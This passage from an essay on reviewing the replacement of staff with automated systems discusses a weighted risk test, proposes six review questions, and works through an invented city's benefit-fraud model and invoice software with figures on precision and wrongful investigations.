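Each risk score runs from 0 to 1. The score for unwritten knowledge, for example, depends on how hard the work is to write down (40%), how long the expertise takes to rebuild (30%) and how much damage mistakes would cause (30%). A job that passes every gate must also have a weighted average risk below 0.60, which catches jobs with several moderate risks.

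Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the test to four invented jobs. Automation would halve the cost of each, so a calculation based only on cost would favor automating all four. Only entering invoices passed every gate. Sorting urgent computer failures failed on resilience, with a score of 0.82, because the company had no manual fallback and five other systems depended on the work. Coaching managers failed on trust, and reviewing major software designs failed on unwritten knowledge.

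These examples show how the test works, but not whether its recommendations are good. The laboratory's staff chose the weights and thresholds by consensus. They have begun comparing the test with past automation decisions, but have no results yet. They also have not checked whether two analysts would describe the same job in the same way. They found that the thresholds could rise by at least 14% without changing any of the four results, but this is not evidence that the thresholds are right.

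One part of the resilience formula seems backwards. A job gets a lower risk score if the people doing it spot new kinds of threats, although losing those people would presumably make the organisation less resilient. This lowers the score by about 0.17, enough to move a job from 0.80 to 0.63 and through the gate. The scores also leave out how many people the new system will affect and how often it will be wrong about them. The test is a useful reminder to consider staff knowledge before buying a system, but a public agency should not rely on it to protect the public.

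### Six questions for replacing people

The questions below combine ideas from these tests with the ways a replacement can change a task. No regulator has adopted them as a standard.

| Subject | Question | Reason for a fresh review |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many more people will the task affect? | The number rises well above what staff handled, or faster than the agency can correct mistakes |
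| Lost checks | What do staff do that the system will not? | A step that prevents mistakes disappears |
| Question answered | What does the system measure or predict? | It differs from what staff were trying to find out |
| Errors | Whom will the system get wrong, and how often? | Errors increase, move to other groups or repeat across many cases |
| Human role | What will the remaining staff have the time, information and power to do? | They cannot reach and act on their own conclusions |
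| Reversibility | Can the agency undo a mistake, or return to the old process? | Harm lasts after a correction, or the old staff and skills are gone |

One worrying answer is enough to trigger a review, as in the nuclear rule. If the agency does not know whether the new process is better or worse, it should treat this as a worrying answer. It should compare each update with the last reviewed version.

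The answers also determine what the review covers. An agency worried only about lost checks can limit its review to those. A review can still end in approval, and the agency must separately meet any legal duty to carry out an assessment.

### A city that investigates ten times as many claims

Suppose a city pays 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 8,000 contain an overpayment. Caseworkers read the files, phone some claimants to clear up anything odd, and then choose 2,000 claims to investigate. Of those, 40% contain an overpayment.

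The city plans to replace these caseworkers with a model trained on past investigations. The model would pick 20,000 claims a year to investigate, and 25% of them would contain an overpayment. The city would withhold part of each claimant's benefit until their investigation ended.

Each year, the caseworkers send 1,200 people whose claims are in order into investigations. The model would send 15,000. It would also find 5,000 overpayments instead of 800, which is a large benefit, but for each extra overpayment it found, it would wrongly send about three more people into investigations.

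A better model could not solve this problem, because only 8,000 claims contain an overpayment. Even a model that found all of them would have to flag 12,000 correct claims to reach 20,000, so its precision could not exceed 40%, the caseworkers' current precision.

The plan gives a worrying answer to all six questions, but the city could change it in several ways. It could cap the model at its 2,000 highest-scoring claims, where its precision would probably be better, say 45%. It could also have a caseworker phone each person before opening an investigation. Suppose these calls clear 60% of the people whose claims are in order, but also wrongly clear 5% of those with an overpayment:

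| Version | Claims picked | Overpayments found | People wrongly investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Model without a cap | 20,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Model without a cap, with calls | 20,000 | 4,750 | 6,000 |
| Model with a cap | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Model with a cap and calls | 2,000 | 855 | 440 |

At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls would take about 333 hours of staff time a year, and 20,000 would take only about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The version without a cap still wrongly investigates five times as many people as the caseworkers did, even though the calls prevent 9,000 wrongful investigations.

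The city does not yet know that the model's precision would be 45%. It could find out with a parallel run, in which caseworkers keep choosing claims for six months while the model makes its own list. Staff would check a random sample of 400 claims from that list against records the city already holds, without contacting anyone or withholding money. This would measure the model's precision to within about five percentage points.

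These changes would narrow the review:

| Subject | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Review: ten times as many claims | No review: 2,000 claims, as before |
| Lost checks | Review: no phone calls | No review: a caseworker calls everyone the model picks |
| Question answered | Review: the model looks for people who resemble those caught before | Review: unchanged |
| Errors | Review: lower precision, and no figures for different groups | Review: better overall precision, but little evidence about small groups |
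| Human role | Review: investigators receive a score without reasons | No review: the caseworker can read the file and drop the case |
| Reversibility | Review: people lose money before anyone decides, and the old team has gone | No review: the city pays in full until it decides, and keeps the team for a year |

The parallel run would not establish whom the errors affect. If the sample included only 40 people from one group, the precision estimate for that group could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The review should therefore examine more cases from small groups. It should also ask whether past investigations fairly reflect who has been overpaid.

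### A clerical replacement that passes

The same city employs clerks to type 2,000 supplier invoices a month into its accounts. It buys software that reads the invoices and fills in the same fields. A manager still compares each entry with the original order before the city pays the supplier.

The software handles the same number of invoices as the clerks did and, like them, copies the amount from each one. In a random sample of 500 invoices, it makes no more mistakes than they made, and its mistakes are no more serious or harder to spot. The manager still checks the work and has the time and documents to catch mistakes. If the software fails, the clerks can resume typing the next day.

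The city can record these answers on one page and go ahead without a fresh review. If the city later lets the software pay invoices without the manager's comparison, it will lose a safeguard and should answer the questions again.

### The costs of review

Reviews can keep worse equipment in use for longer. In *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2018), Thomas and Scarola called the process of qualifying digital equipment "a major impediment" to replacing ageing analogue controls in nuclear plants. NEI, the industry's trade body, reports in *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* that agreeing on new guidance took more than three years and over 50 public meetings.

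The NRC is trying to reduce this burden. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that would let owners use risk calculations to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect. Owners could also adopt some new methods of analysis without having each one approved. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC would review an owner's process for checking its computer models instead of reviewing each model. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that a separate rule, which lets companies reuse evidence from government reactor projects, is already final.

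Delaying the version with a cap and calls would also harm people in the invented city. It wrongly investigates 760 fewer people a year than the caseworkers do, so a six-month delay would lead to about 380 more wrongful investigations. But delaying the original plan by six months would spare about 6,900 people a wrongful investigation. This difference is a good argument for making the review proportionate to the risk. The city could examine the revised plan quickly and reserve a long review for any proposal to remove the cap.

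The city could also introduce the model in stages. It could start with, say, 2,000 claims a year and agree in advance to raise the cap to 3,000 if precision stays above 40% for six months and no group does much worse than the rest. If precision turned out to be only 25%, the model would wrongly pick 1,500 people a year at the first stage instead of 15,000. Like the FDA's plans, this would avoid a new review for every expected change.

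Another objection is that reviewing only the new process favours the old one, however bad it is. Amsterdam, for example, went back to caseworkers it knew to be biased. In the invented city, caseworkers wrongly send 1,200 people a year for investigation, and nobody has to justify that figure unless someone proposes to change it.

This objection is largely right. The railway regulation suggests a partial answer. It lets a railway judge a new system against a reference system, which it defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". An agency should likewise have to show that its existing process is acceptable before using it as a benchmark. If the evidence shows the old process is harmful, the agency has a reason to speed up the review or fix the old process in the meantime.

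A review can also become a formality. NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in how plant owners evaluated digital changes and recorded their reasons. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could adjust their test's settings to approve cost cuts under "procedural cover". The six questions have the same weakness, since a manager who wants to launch a system can write "no significant change" beside each one.

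Before the launch, the city could publish a forecast that the model will lead to no more than 500 wrongful investigations in its first year, and agree to suspend the model if the number is higher. Such a forecast is harder to fake than a reassurance. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should count the cases. That person would need to check a random sample of closed investigations, because some people who did nothing wrong will repay the money without complaining.
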